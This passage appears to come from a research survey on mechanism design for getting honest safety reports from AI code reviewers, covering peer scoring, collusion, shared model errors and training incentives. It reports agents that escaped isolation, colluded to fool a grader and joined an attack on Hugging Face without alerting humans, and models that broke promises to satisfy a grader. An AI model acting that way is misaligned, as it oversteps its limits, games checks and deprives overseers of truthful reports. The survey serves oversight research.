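The overseer can make fewer checks if it inspects every case where the reports disagree. A reviewer that lies while the other is honest is then certain to be inspected, and a penalty of 12.5 is enough to deter it in the example. But two reviewers that always report "safe" never disagree, so the overseer must still inspect some matching reports at random. Gao and colleagues suggest that choosing checks based on the reports might detect such behaviour more efficiently, but leave this for future work.

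### Lies that cost more the larger they are

In *Competition in costly talk*, Vaccari (2023) studies two opposed reporters that both know the state and lose more by telling larger lies. The losses Vaccari describes include the time and effort needed to misrepresent information and reduced credibility.

In his introductory example, the state is a number, and the overseer should install a change if that number is zero or above. The eager reviewer gains 1 if the change is installed, and the wary one gains 1 if it is rejected. Each reports a number and loses an amount equal to the distance between that number and the true state. The overseer can't commit to a rule, and in equilibrium it installs the change if the average of the two reports is zero or above.

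If the state is 0.5 or more, the wary reviewer would have to report below −0.5 to get a rejection. It would lose at least as much by lying as it could gain, so both reviewers tell the truth. If the state is 0.25, the wary reviewer could reverse an honest eager reviewer's decision by reporting just below −0.25, and would lose only about 0.5 by doing so. The eager reviewer therefore sometimes exaggerates to prevent the reversal. In equilibrium, each tells the truth half of the time. Otherwise, the eager reviewer reports a random number between 0.25 and 0.75, and the wary one reports a number between −0.75 and −0.25.

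The wary reviewer gets its way if it lies and the eager one is honest, or if both lie and its own lie is the more extreme. The probability of a wrong decision is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 37.5%. The same reasoning gives the figures for other states:

| Distance of the state from zero | Chance that each reviewer tells the truth | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 37.5% |
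| 0.4 | 80% | 18% |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 0 |

Opposed reviewers that faced no penalty for lying would reveal nothing about this choice. With the penalty here, the overseer decides correctly when the state is clearly good or bad, but often errs in close cases. If the penalty for each unit of lying were doubled, errors would occur only when the state is within 0.25 of zero.

In other equilibria, the overseer always decides correctly. In one, it installs only if the eager reviewer reports at least 1. The eager reviewer loses more than 1 by reporting 1 if the state is negative and at most 1 otherwise, so it reports that high only when installation is right. But if both reviewers truthfully reported 0.3, the overseer would have to reject, even though the simplest explanation is that the state is 0.3 and the eager reviewer failed to exaggerate. Vaccari proves that no equilibrium in which the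 overseer always decides correctly survives a small chance that the overseer misreads reports. The equilibria that do survive reveal the state only part of the time.

This limit depends on the overseer being unable to commit in advance. If it could bind itself to reject any figure below 1, it could use the rule with the eager reviewer alone, but it would have to know how much the reviewer loses by lying relative to its stake.

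### Which reports from AI systems the overseer can check

The same kind of record can belong to different classes, depending on who produced it:

| What the AI system provides | What the overseer can do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A failing test or a working attack | Run it again | Evidence of a flaw |
| A machine-checked proof | Run the proof checker | Evidence of the property it states |
| A passing test | Run it again | Evidence about that test only |
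| An account of its work, where the overseer's own software keeps a log | Compare some accounts with the log | Spot check |
| A log that the system wrote itself | Compare it with other records | Costly lie, if a larger fabrication is harder to keep consistent |
| A judgement that the code has no serious flaw | Have a specialist review a sample | Spot check, for flaws the specialist can find |
| A judgement that no specialist can assess | Nothing directly | None |
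| A statement about its own aims | Nothing directly | None |

Passing tests can mislead because the system may choose which ones to show. A reviewer that runs 100 tests can submit the 95 that passed and leave out the rest. If the overseer's software records every run, the overseer can find the missing results and penalise the reviewer for hiding them. How useful a proof is depends on the property it establishes. For example, a proof that code never crashes does not rule out that it sends passwords to a stranger.

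A log that the system wrote makes lying harder only if fabricating the log takes real effort. A capable language model may be able to produce a long, consistent false record with almost as little effort as a short one, in which case the log is no better than a bare claim.

If no specialist can assess a judgement, the probability of detection is zero. The product *qdF* is then also zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter a false report. The overseer has to compare the judgement with other reports or wait for an outcome that bears on it.

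## False reports that the reporters make together

Comparing reports can't expose a lie that every reporter tells. If five reviewers all call an unsafe change safe, the overseer gets the same reports that five honest reviewers would give about a safe one, so any rule that depends only on the reports leads to the same action in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the overseer needs information from another source, such as a spot check, a failing test or the eventual outcome.

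Reviewers can all lie without agreeing to, because each expects the others to lie. They can also form a *coalition*, a group that changes its reports together. Honest reviewers can all miss the same flaw, in which case rewarding honesty won't help.

### Making truth the only equilibrium

Most of the mechanisms described so far make honesty one equilibrium among several, and in many of them another equilibrium is for all the reviewers to say "safe" every time. In a paper that circulated from 1977, Eric Maskin asked when a mechanism can guarantee the right action in every equilibrium, if all the reporters know the state. He found a necessary condition, *monotonicity*, which *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals* (Dutta and Sen, 2011) restates. If action *a* is right in state *R* but wrong in state *R*′, there must be some reporter who likes *a* at least as much as some alternative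 *b* in *R*, but prefers *b* to *a* in *R*′.

If a set of reports is an equilibrium in state *R* and leads the overseer to take action *a*, no reporter can get an action it prefers by changing only its own report. If no reporter likes *a* less, relative to the other actions, in state *R*′, the same reports are also an equilibrium there. The overseer then takes *a* again, even though it is the wrong action in *R*′.

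The condition can hold when the reporters have opposed biases. Suppose the right share of computers is 40%, an eager reviewer wants 10 points more than the right share, and a wary one wants 10 points less. If both report 50%, the overseer can offer to let the wary reviewer replace 50% with 29%. If 50% were right, the wary reviewer would decline, because it would want 40%, which is closer to 50% than to 29%. But the right share is 40%, so it wants 30% and accepts. The false reports are therefore not an equilibrium. With two eager reviewers, no such offer works, because both want 50%.

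Two reviewers that always want a change installed fail the condition for the same reason, since their preferences are the same whether the change is safe or unsafe. A rule based only on reports therefore gives them the same game, with the same equilibria, in both cases. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012) point out in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* that switching to another standard definition of equilibrium hardly ever helps.

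Maskin also showed that with three or more reporters, monotonicity is enough if *No Veto Power* also holds, meaning that an action counts as right whenever all the reporters, or all but one, rank it first. In the usual proofs, if the reports conflict too much, the reporter that named the highest whole number chooses the action. Any losing reporter could have won by naming a higher number, so this contest has no equilibrium unless nearly every reporter already gets its favourite action. The contest removes bad equilibria in theory, but it gives little idea of what real reporters would do.

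Mechanisms in which the parties take turns can achieve more. John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 that such mechanisms can secure almost any desired result when everyone knows the state, as *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) recounts. Their result uses a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which each party's plan must be its best choice even after unexpected moves. This rules out equilibria that depend on threats no party would carry out.

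The result also depends on everyone being certain of the state. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) proves that with arbitrarily small doubts, Moore and Repullo's mechanism doesn't produce even approximately truthful reports and has equilibria with bad outcomes. More generally, if a goal violates Maskin's condition, some tiny doubt creates a bad equilibrium in any sequential mechanism for reaching it. These mechanisms can fail because an unexpected move can make a party question what it saw itself. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* replies that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only doubts that fit this assumption.

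In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017) tested these mechanisms in a laboratory with buyers and sellers. The mechanisms failed to produce the truth in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth.

### A slight preference for honesty

These limits apply to reporters that care only about results. In *Role of honesty in full implementation*, Matsushima (2008) assumes that people also dislike lying when it brings them no benefit, and shows that even a slight dislike can remove unwanted equilibria. Dutta and Sen call a reporter *partially honest* if it strictly prefers to tell the truth whenever doing so gets it a result at least as good as lying would, but still lies when lying gets it a better one.

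Holden and colleagues give a mechanism for two reporters that fits the software example. One reviewer is the decider, and the overseer installs the change if the decider says "safe" and rejects it otherwise. The other reviewer is the witness, whose report affects only the decider's score. If the two reports differ, the decider loses 15 points.

Suppose installation is worth 10 points to each reviewer and telling the truth is worth 0.1 to the witness. When the change is unsafe, the payoffs are:

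| Decider's report | Witness says "unsafe" | Witness says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | Decider 0, witness 0.1 | Decider −15, witness 0 |
| "Safe" | Decider −5, witness 10.1 | Decider 10, witness 10 |

When the change is unsafe, the witness gets 0.1 more by saying "unsafe", whatever the decider does. A decider that predicts this also tells the truth, because it gets 0 for the truth and −5 for the lie. By the same reasoning, both report a safe change as safe, and there is no other equilibrium. Without the 0.1, the witness would get the same payoff whatever it said, and both saying "safe" about an unsafe change would also be an equilibrium.

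The overseer only has to make the penalty larger than the decider's stake, so it again needs an upper limit on that stake. If both reviewers have the slight preference for honesty, the overseer can assign the two roles either way. Holden and colleagues show that, unlike Moore and Repullo's mechanism, this one still works when a party is slightly unsure what the other wants.

Larger doubts about the witness's honesty can lead the decider to lie. Suppose the decider thinks the witness will report honestly with probability *h* and will otherwise say "safe". If the change is unsafe, the decider expects −15(1 − *h*) from telling the truth and 10 − 15*h* from lying, so it tells the truth only if *h* is at least 5/6. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but never below 1/2.

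The witness must also give no weight to the decider's penalty. When the witness expects the decider to lie, it expects to gain 0.1 points by being honest and the decider to lose 15 as a result. If the witness values the decider's points at even 0.7% of its own, that loss outweighs its gain, and both saying "safe" is an equilibrium again.

Dutta and Sen prove that, with three or more reporters, one partially honest reporter is enough to secure any goal that satisfies No Veto Power, even if the overseer doesn't know which reporter it is. Their mechanism acts on a report if all the reporters, or all but one, agree on it, and otherwise uses the number-naming contest. If all the reporters tell the same lie, the partially honest one can switch to the truth without changing the action, so it does. The result also holds if one particular reporter is partially honest only with some small probability.

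No Veto Power fails when all three reviewers always rank installation first, even when the change is unsafe. The overseer can avoid this by also giving them a fixed number of points to divide. Each reviewer's first choice is then an outcome in which it gets all the points, so no two reviewers share a first choice.

Two reporters are harder to deal with, even if both are partially honest. Dutta and Sen show that the overseer still needs a disagreement outcome that deters both possible liars, such as the month-long shutdown. Even then, any action that both reporters rank first must count as right. Holden and colleagues' mechanism is not subject to these limits because the overseer can penalise one reviewer without affecting the other.

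### How training can settle on silence

An overseer that trains its reporters also has to consider which equilibrium the training will reach. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies agents that share a reward for completed tasks. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it, but the whole team then loses the reward. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent.

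Suppose four copies of one model see an unsafe task worth 1 point to the team, and their fines total 1.5 points on average if all four stay silent. The team then gets an average of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points by staying silent and 0 by reporting, so it does better by reporting.

However, a team that has already learned to stay silent may not discover this. If each copy starts reporting 1% of the time, the task stops about 4% of the time, because any one of the four can stop it. The team loses about 0.04 points from the task and saves only 0.015 in fines, so training pushes it back towards silence. If *p* is the probability that each copy stays silent, the expected reward is *p*⁴ − 1.5*p*. Training leads to silence if *p* starts above about 0.72 and to reporting if it starts below that. The auditor would have to raise the average fines above 4 points to get a completely silent team to start reporting.

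Much smaller fines are enough if the four witnesses are trained separately. If the auditor concentrates its checks on one witness, an average fine of just over 1 point is enough to train that witness to report, whatever the others do. The task then never finishes, so the others gain nothing by staying silent, and a tiny fine is enough to make them report too.

Casheekar and Tangirala tested the idea on small neural networks that had learned to stay silent. Giving the witnesses of each task different networks reduced the share of completed unsafe tasks by 34 percentage points, compared with grouping the agents at random. But only 9 of 48 runs stopped nearly all unsafe tasks while still completing at least 90% of legitimate ones. When all agents shared one network, no run met this standard if the copies chose independently, but all 48 did if a single random draw decided for every copy. With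 a shared draw, a small increase in reporting stops the task no more often than it avoids the fines, so the obstacle disappears. The experiments used simple one-step games, and language models may learn differently.

### Coalitions

A mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful reporting can still fail if several reporters change their reports together. *Resilient Information Aggregation* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) calls an equilibrium *k*-resilient if no group of up to *k* reporters can gain by coordinating a change in their reports. In the paper's main model, every reporter knows the state, and a go-between uses the reports to recommend one of two actions.

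If coalitions always include fewer than half of the reporters, the go-between can believe the majority. The reporters' preferences then don't matter, and the go-between can produce any result that is at least as good for the overseer as acting without reports. If coalitions can be larger, the best rule depends on the reporters' preferences. The number of possible coalitions grows exponentially with the number of reporters, but Arieli and colleagues show that with *m* states, *m*² conditions cover them all, so a computer can find the best rule efficiently.

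Suppose five reviewers all want every change installed. The overseer can resist larger coalitions by requiring more of them to say "safe", since none of them would falsely call a safe change unsafe. But this makes honest mistakes more harmful. The table assumes that each reviewer independently misreads one change in ten:

| "Safe" reports required | Largest coalition that can't get an unsafe change installed without someone else's mistake | Safe changes rejected when all are honest |
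|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 41% |

Now suppose three of the five reviewers are eager, two are wary, and coalitions can have three members. If the eager reviewers say "safe" and the wary ones say "unsafe", either group may be lying, so the overseer learns nothing useful, just as with one eager and one wary reviewer. If coalitions can have only two members, the overseer can follow the majority and learn the state.

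Majority rules also depend on who counts as a separate reporter. Arieli and colleagues note that people online can easily invent extra identities. An overseer that adds copies of one model gets more votes, but no more protection from a coalition if those copies can coordinate.

Coalitions can exploit rewards too. Cremer and McLean's bets pay a reporter for predicting another's report, which is easy if the two have agreed on what to say. In 2000, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied such collusion among people with correlated private information about how much they value a shared project. Even a slight correlation lets the organiser reach the best decision at no extra expense if nobody colludes, but it barely helps once people do, and the organiser then has to distort the decision. The distortion almost disappears as the correlation becomes nearly perfect. In their model, though,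 what people want depends on what they know, which isn't true of reviewers whose goal is always installation.

### Language models that act together

Researchers have begun to measure whether language models form coalitions. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents shared tasks, such as assigning software work or transferring hospital patients, and let some of the agents talk privately. They compared the group's result with its result when everyone cooperated, and had a language model judge the conversations.

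Most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to favour their private group without being told to. The agents' words and actions often differed, as when they planned to collude and then chose actions that did not harm the wider group. An overseer that reads only the messages could therefore raise false alarms, and one that looks only at results could miss failed attempts. The measure also covers mild behaviour. In one of the paper's examples of unprompted collusion, an agent only proposes dividing up the tasks to avoid duplicated work.

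A much larger group formed by accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, later examined what happened, together with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the automated grader. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

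The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert humans or considered it. They found none that tried and between three and six that considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting wasn't their job, some saw no easy way to reach a human, and some raised the problem with the other agents instead. The investigators relied on AI systems for much of the search and warn that these systems were often unreliable, so they may have missed cases.

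The incident is a reason for an overseer not to count on reporters to volunteer what they know about each other. It is weaker evidence about how they would answer a direct question or behave if reporting earned them a reward. Casheekar and Tangirala note that these agents had separate tasks and no team reward that could have taught them to stay silent.

Most of the mechanisms in the literature assume that each reporter cares only about its own reward and the overseer's decision. Reporters that also care about each other's rewards can undo even Holden and colleagues' mechanism. METR found agents that wrote of helping their "peers" and ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, although many of these agents believed they had already failed.

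### Mistakes that different models share

A second honest reviewer is most useful if it makes mistakes on different changes from the first. Suppose each reviewer misses one flaw in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss one flaw in a hundred. If each also misses half of the flaws that the other misses, both miss five in a hundred.

Different language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common.

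Shared mistakes also affect an overseer that uses one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers tempt almost anyone. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and still found more shared failures than chance would produce. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the least alike. They measured likeness by how much a compression program could shorten two models' texts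 by storing them together, after allowing for how often each character appeared. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference to the excess.

An overseer could therefore use such a measure to pick reviewers that share fewer mistakes, but the measure is only weakly linked to shared mistakes, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. Even the least similar models shared more failures than chance would predict.

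If reviewers can only label a change "safe" or "unsafe", any two that are wrong about it will give the same answer, so agreement between wrong answers matters less than how often they are wrong about the same change. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can hurt a majority vote. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On the questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The vote was also less accurate because it gave weaker models equal weight with the best one.

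Forecasts show how little another model can add. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has correlation *ρ*, averaging their forecasts leaves a fraction *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n* of a single forecaster's error variance:

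| Forecasts averaged | Variance left if the correlation is 0.2 | Variance left if the correlation is 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 89% |
| 3 | 47% | 85% |
| 10 | 28% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 77% |

So two people would reduce the error more than any number of models with this correlation. GPT-4o is no longer current, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that more capable models may share even more of their mistakes.

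Adding a reviewer helps more if it can prove what it finds. On 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, although the majority often outvoted it. If a reviewer can support its answer with a failing test, the overseer can act on the test whatever the vote, so only one reviewer needs to notice the flaw. All 15 models were wrong on the other 1.6% of questions. An overseer can estimate how often its own reviewers all fail together by giving them changes with known flaws, but the estimate will be too low if those flaws are easier to find than the unknown ones.

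## When training has shaped the reporters' preferences

Most rules that rely on scores or penalties need an upper limit on the reporters' stake. When the reporters are people, the overseer can often work one out. A contractor who falsely reports that a bridge is finished, for example, gains at most the remaining payment. The overseer has no such contract to consult for the AI software reviewers. If they want changes installed, that preference came from training without anyone choosing it, and it isn't obvious what it means to say that a trained system prefers anything.

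### What "preferences" can mean in a trained system

Bergemann and colleagues discuss three readings of the word "preference". On the literal reading, a system prefers whatever its training reinforced. If training rewarded the reviewers each time someone accepted a piece of code, they want people to accept code. The overseer of a code review has at most partial control over these preferences. A language model first learns to predict text and is then trained further on many kinds of tasks, each with its own rewards, and the overseer controls at most the last part of this training. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting preference is often opaque.

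On the second reading, preferences are a compact description of stable choices. If a reviewer's choices are consistent enough, the overseer can assign each outcome a number so that the reviewer always picks the available outcome with the highest number. The stake is then the smallest reward for honesty that gets the reviewer to report a flaw it could otherwise hide, regardless of the reviewer's internal workings. On the third reading, coherent preferences are a standard that strong systems will tend towards, because competitors could exploit systems with incoherent preferences. This is a forecast about future systems, so an overseer can't use it to determine what today's reviewers want.

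Some evidence supports the literal reading. In an experiment in *The Value Axis* (2026), training 50 models to pick a particular word over random alternatives also raised the models' internal value for that word, even in ordinary sentences. The effect can be small. When ten more models learned to avoid a word, the share of tests in which that word had the lowest internal value rose only from 21.9% to 27.3%.

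Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the further assumption that a trained system will pursue reward itself. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens the habits of spotting trash and picking it up. The robot may later learn that pressing a button produces the reward, but training has never strengthened a habit of pressing it. Selecting systems for high reward doesn't establish that they will pursue reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that accompanied the reward in training.

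A reviewer that earned rewards for accepted code could therefore have come to want reward, acceptance, or code that looks tidy. All three motives produce the same behaviour in training, but only a desire for reward makes the reviewer care about a peer score for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds the possibility of a system that wants influence after deployment and would give up reward to get it. A score would sway such a system only if it affected which systems the company deploys.

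Turner's essay didn't analyse language models, which have usually been trained on text about rewards and graders before anyone starts to reward them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such models act on what they believe their grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on made-up documents. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while the developer's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

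| Model from OpenAI's o3 training run | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

Training made o3 far more responsive to its beliefs about the grader. Across 14 sets of coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with the grader, while its choices between other parties changed little. This trend varied between tests. The versions tested had received no safety training, and o3 is now an old model.

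A system like the late version would respond to scores roughly as the theory assumes. But it responds to what it believes about the grader, so a scoring rule it doesn't believe the grader is using will have little effect. Its honesty may also disappear when it thinks nobody is grading.

### How stable the preferences are

The second reading requires only consistent choices, which researchers can test. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Different models also ranked types of questions similarly, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79.

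The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, a preference that bears directly on honest reporting. A model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only an estimated one time in seven. Wang and colleagues also argue that many of the preferences have no clear source in the training objectives. For example, more capable models were more averse to tedious tasks, although training often rewards models for doing them. An overseer therefore can't infer a reviewer's stake from a list of what its training rewarded.

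Models looked less consistent on a different test. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 59% of the comparisons when it could reason first and in 41% when it couldn't. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 74% and 54%, so coherence did not always increase with model size.

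The test is strict, because a small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. But it is closer to what a reward scheme needs than a count of cycles is. An overseer that raises the reward for honesty makes that option better and relies on the reporter choosing it more often as a result.

The strength of a preference also depends on the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices with no surrounding task and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked broad categories of outcomes in roughly the same order across these settings, but their exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region they treated as equal to one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes coherent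 choices about economic matters from choices that ignore irrelevant features. It proposes six consistency tests to run before estimating any preference, which would also be sensible before estimating a stake.

A stake is also an exchange rate, because it is the amount of reward that a reviewer values as much as an installation. On this evidence, an overseer can trust a measured ranking of very different outcomes more than a measured stake. This is a reason to prefer rules that need only a ranking, such as threatening a shutdown that both reviewers like less than either decision.

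### What not knowing the stake costs

In the peer-scoring example, two reviewers each read a change correctly 90% of the time, and the overseer multiplies their scores by Λ. If the other reviewer is honest, a lie lowers a reviewer's expected score by 0.82Λ. At most, the lie turns a certain rejection into a certain installation, which is worth the stake *g*. Honesty is therefore sure to be the better choice if

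0.82Λ ≥ *g*, or Λ ≥ 1.22*g*.

The earlier figure of 0.22*g* was lower because it depends on a rule under which an honest peer blocks most of the installations that a lie could cause. A scale of 1.22*g* is enough whatever rule the overseer uses to turn reports into decisions.

If the overseer knows that the stake is at most 10, a scale of 12.2 is enough. If it instead measured a stake of 10 in a test, and the stake grows by a factor of 2.47 in a real review, the overseer needs a scale of about 30. Even a scale of 30 leaves little margin, because 2.47 was only the median change in the study by Trhlik and colleagues.

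Without an upper limit on *g*, no scale is guaranteed to be large enough, because a stake above 0.82Λ is always possible. The overseer may still be able to estimate how likely large stakes are. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the stake exceeds 100, a 1% chance that it exceeds 1,000, and so on. A scale of 1,220 then has a 1% risk of being too small, and each further tenfold reduction in risk requires a scale ten times larger. The penalty for failing a spot check has to grow in the same way.

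Some rules avoid this problem because the stake cancels out, as in the army commander's rule, but they require other things, such as many reporters who make independent mistakes.

### Why a larger reward may change nothing

The overseer can make training scores as large as it likes, but multiplying every reward by 100 has almost no effect, because common training methods rescale each update based on the typical size of recent ones. The overseer instead has to raise the score for honesty relative to the other rewards in the same training, such as a reward for code that users accept.

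Even then, the score may not change a preference that the reviewer acquired earlier. Suppose a reviewer values an installation at 10 and a point of score at 1. It reports every flaw in training whether the scale is 13 or 1,300, so it scores as well as a reviewer that reports flaws simply because it found them. Højmark and colleagues point out that training cannot penalise a strategy of pursuing reward if that strategy already earns high reward. Once the company uses the reviewer without scoring its reports, only the preference for installation is left to influence them.

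A reviewer that ignores points when it decides what to report hides flaws during training and scores badly, and training then weakens whatever led it to hide them. Large scores can therefore change this reviewer, at least in situations that resemble its training. Scores are less likely to change the preferences of a reviewer that pursues points.

For the reviewer that pursues points, the overseer can keep scoring a random share of reports after deployment. If it scores 5% of them and the reviewer can't tell which, the expected loss from a lie falls to a twentieth of what it was, so the scale must rise from 1.22*g* to 24.4*g* to compensate. This also requires the reviewer to still care about points after deployment, which may depend on whether it expects further training.

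### Honesty can be optimal and still not be learned

Even reporters whose only preference is the training reward may not learn the behaviour that earns the most of it. The team studied by Casheekar and Tangirala shares a reward for finished tasks, and an auditor fines members that stay silent about unsafe ones. Suppose each unsafe task has *k* witnesses, and all of them are copies of one model that independently stay silent with probability *p*. Let *B* be the total reward for finishing the tasks and *D* the total expected fine if everyone is silent. The team's expected reward is

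*J*(*p*) = *Bp*ᵏ − *Dp*.

Silence by everyone brings *B* − *D* and reporting by everyone brings 0, so reporting is better whenever *D* is greater than *B*. But training follows the slope of *J*, which is *kB* − *D* when *p* = 1. The slope counts the reward *k* times because any one of the *k* copies can stop a task. A silent team therefore learns to report only if *D* is greater than *kB*. When *D* lies between *B* and *kB*, the result depends on where training starts, and the dividing point is

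*p*\* = (*D*/*kB*)^(1/(*k*−1)).

With *B* = 1, *D* = 1.5 and *k* = 4, this gives the threshold of about 0.72 from the earlier example. Doubling the fines raises the threshold only to 0.91, so a team that stays silent 95% of the time would still drift back to complete silence.

An auditor can do better by choosing whom to fine. Casheekar and Tangirala treat copies that share one probability of silence as a group, and give a condition that the auditor can check one group at a time. The auditor looks for a group whose expected fines exceed the rewards for all the tasks its members witness, counting each task once for every member that witnesses it. That group will learn to report regardless of what the other groups do. Its reports will stop those tasks, so the auditor can leave them out when checking the remaining groups.

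If the auditor can cross off every group, exact training from any starting point short of complete certainty leads them all to report. If the auditor gets stuck, the remaining groups stay silent when they start close enough to silence, except in borderline cases.

For example, suppose one reviewer witnesses two unsafe tasks worth 1 point each. A second reviewer also witnesses the first task, a third also witnesses the second task, and the company trains all three separately. Expected fines of 0.9 for each reviewer total 2.7, which makes reporting by all better than silence by all. But when all three are almost always silent, reporting would lose the first reviewer 2 points and each of the others 1 point, so none of them learns to report. Expected fines of 2.1 for the first reviewer and 0.1 for each of the others total only 2.3, but with these the first reviewer learns to report, and the others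 then have nothing to gain from silence.

Experiments with small neural networks confirmed that where audits are placed matters. With the same audit budget, 57% of unsafe tasks still finished when the auditor followed the condition, compared with almost 100% when it spread audits evenly. A plan that maximized fines relative to what any coalition could gain from silence also left nearly all unsafe tasks running. An auditor that considers only what reporters gain from silence can therefore misjudge what they will learn from a plan.

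Meeting the condition was usually not enough in practice. Only 22 of these 192 runs stopped nearly all unsafe tasks while letting legitimate ones finish. One likely reason is that the silent networks almost never reported anything. In the typical case, a batch of training examples had an 82% chance of containing no report of an unsafe task. Without such a report, the network can't learn from the reward for reporting, however large it is. In a smaller set of runs, training for four times as long reduced the share of unsafe tasks that finished from 42% to 27%.

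The 34-point advantage that separating witnesses had over random grouping in the earlier results fell to 26 points when the random groups got audits designed for them. When both arrangements also had twice the budget, the advantage fell to about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

The single random draw let all 48 runs with a shared network recover, but it also makes the team report or stay silent together, so the team can't stop an unsafe task while letting a safe one beside it continue. The shared draw also changed how the networks explored, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the change in incentives.

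### Rules that learn about the reporters

An overseer that uses peer scores usually has to know how honest reports relate to each other. It could estimate this from past reports, but only if those reports were honest. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this problem. The overseer starts with rewards that make honesty the best choice under every relationship it can't yet rule out. As reports arrive, it narrows the range of possible relationships and reduces the rewards.

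The example of the two reviewers with 90% accuracy shows why an overseer needs to offer larger rewards for honesty when it is less certain how often changes are safe. If the overseer knows that half of all changes are safe, it can award 0.5 points whenever the reviewers' reports match. An honest report then earns 0.32 points more on average than a lie. If the overseer knows only that between 50% and 95% of changes are safe, this rule can fail, because a reviewer that sees a flaw may still expect its peer to say "safe".

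Awarding 0.27 points when both say "safe" and 0.73 when both say "unsafe" makes honesty the better choice across the whole range, but the advantage may be as small as 0.087 points. To give the reviewers as strong a reason to be honest as before, the overseer would have to multiply these rewards by about 3.7. With better estimates, the overseer can use a smaller multiplier.

Han and colleagues prove that their rule keeps honesty optimal with high probability. With *N* reporters and *T* tasks, its total overpayment compared with a rule set with full information from the start grows roughly in proportion to *N*√*T*, so the average overpayment per task halves when the number of tasks quadruples. No adaptive rule can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

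The method doesn't reveal the reporters' stake. It assumes that they care only about their own reward in the current round. If they cared about later rounds, they might misreport early to teach the overseer a false relationship and benefit from it later. The method also assumes that the reporters' accuracy stays the same, but further training could change how often AI reviewers err and which mistakes they share.

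The reporters may be learning too. Feng (2022) studies learners with *no regret* in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, meaning that in the long run they do at least as well as the best single strategy would have done. Feng shows that having no regret doesn't guarantee that they learn to be truthful. For example, under the rule that subtracts agreement across different tasks, if one reviewer always says "safe", the other's score averages zero whatever it reports, so it can also say "safe" every time and have no regret.

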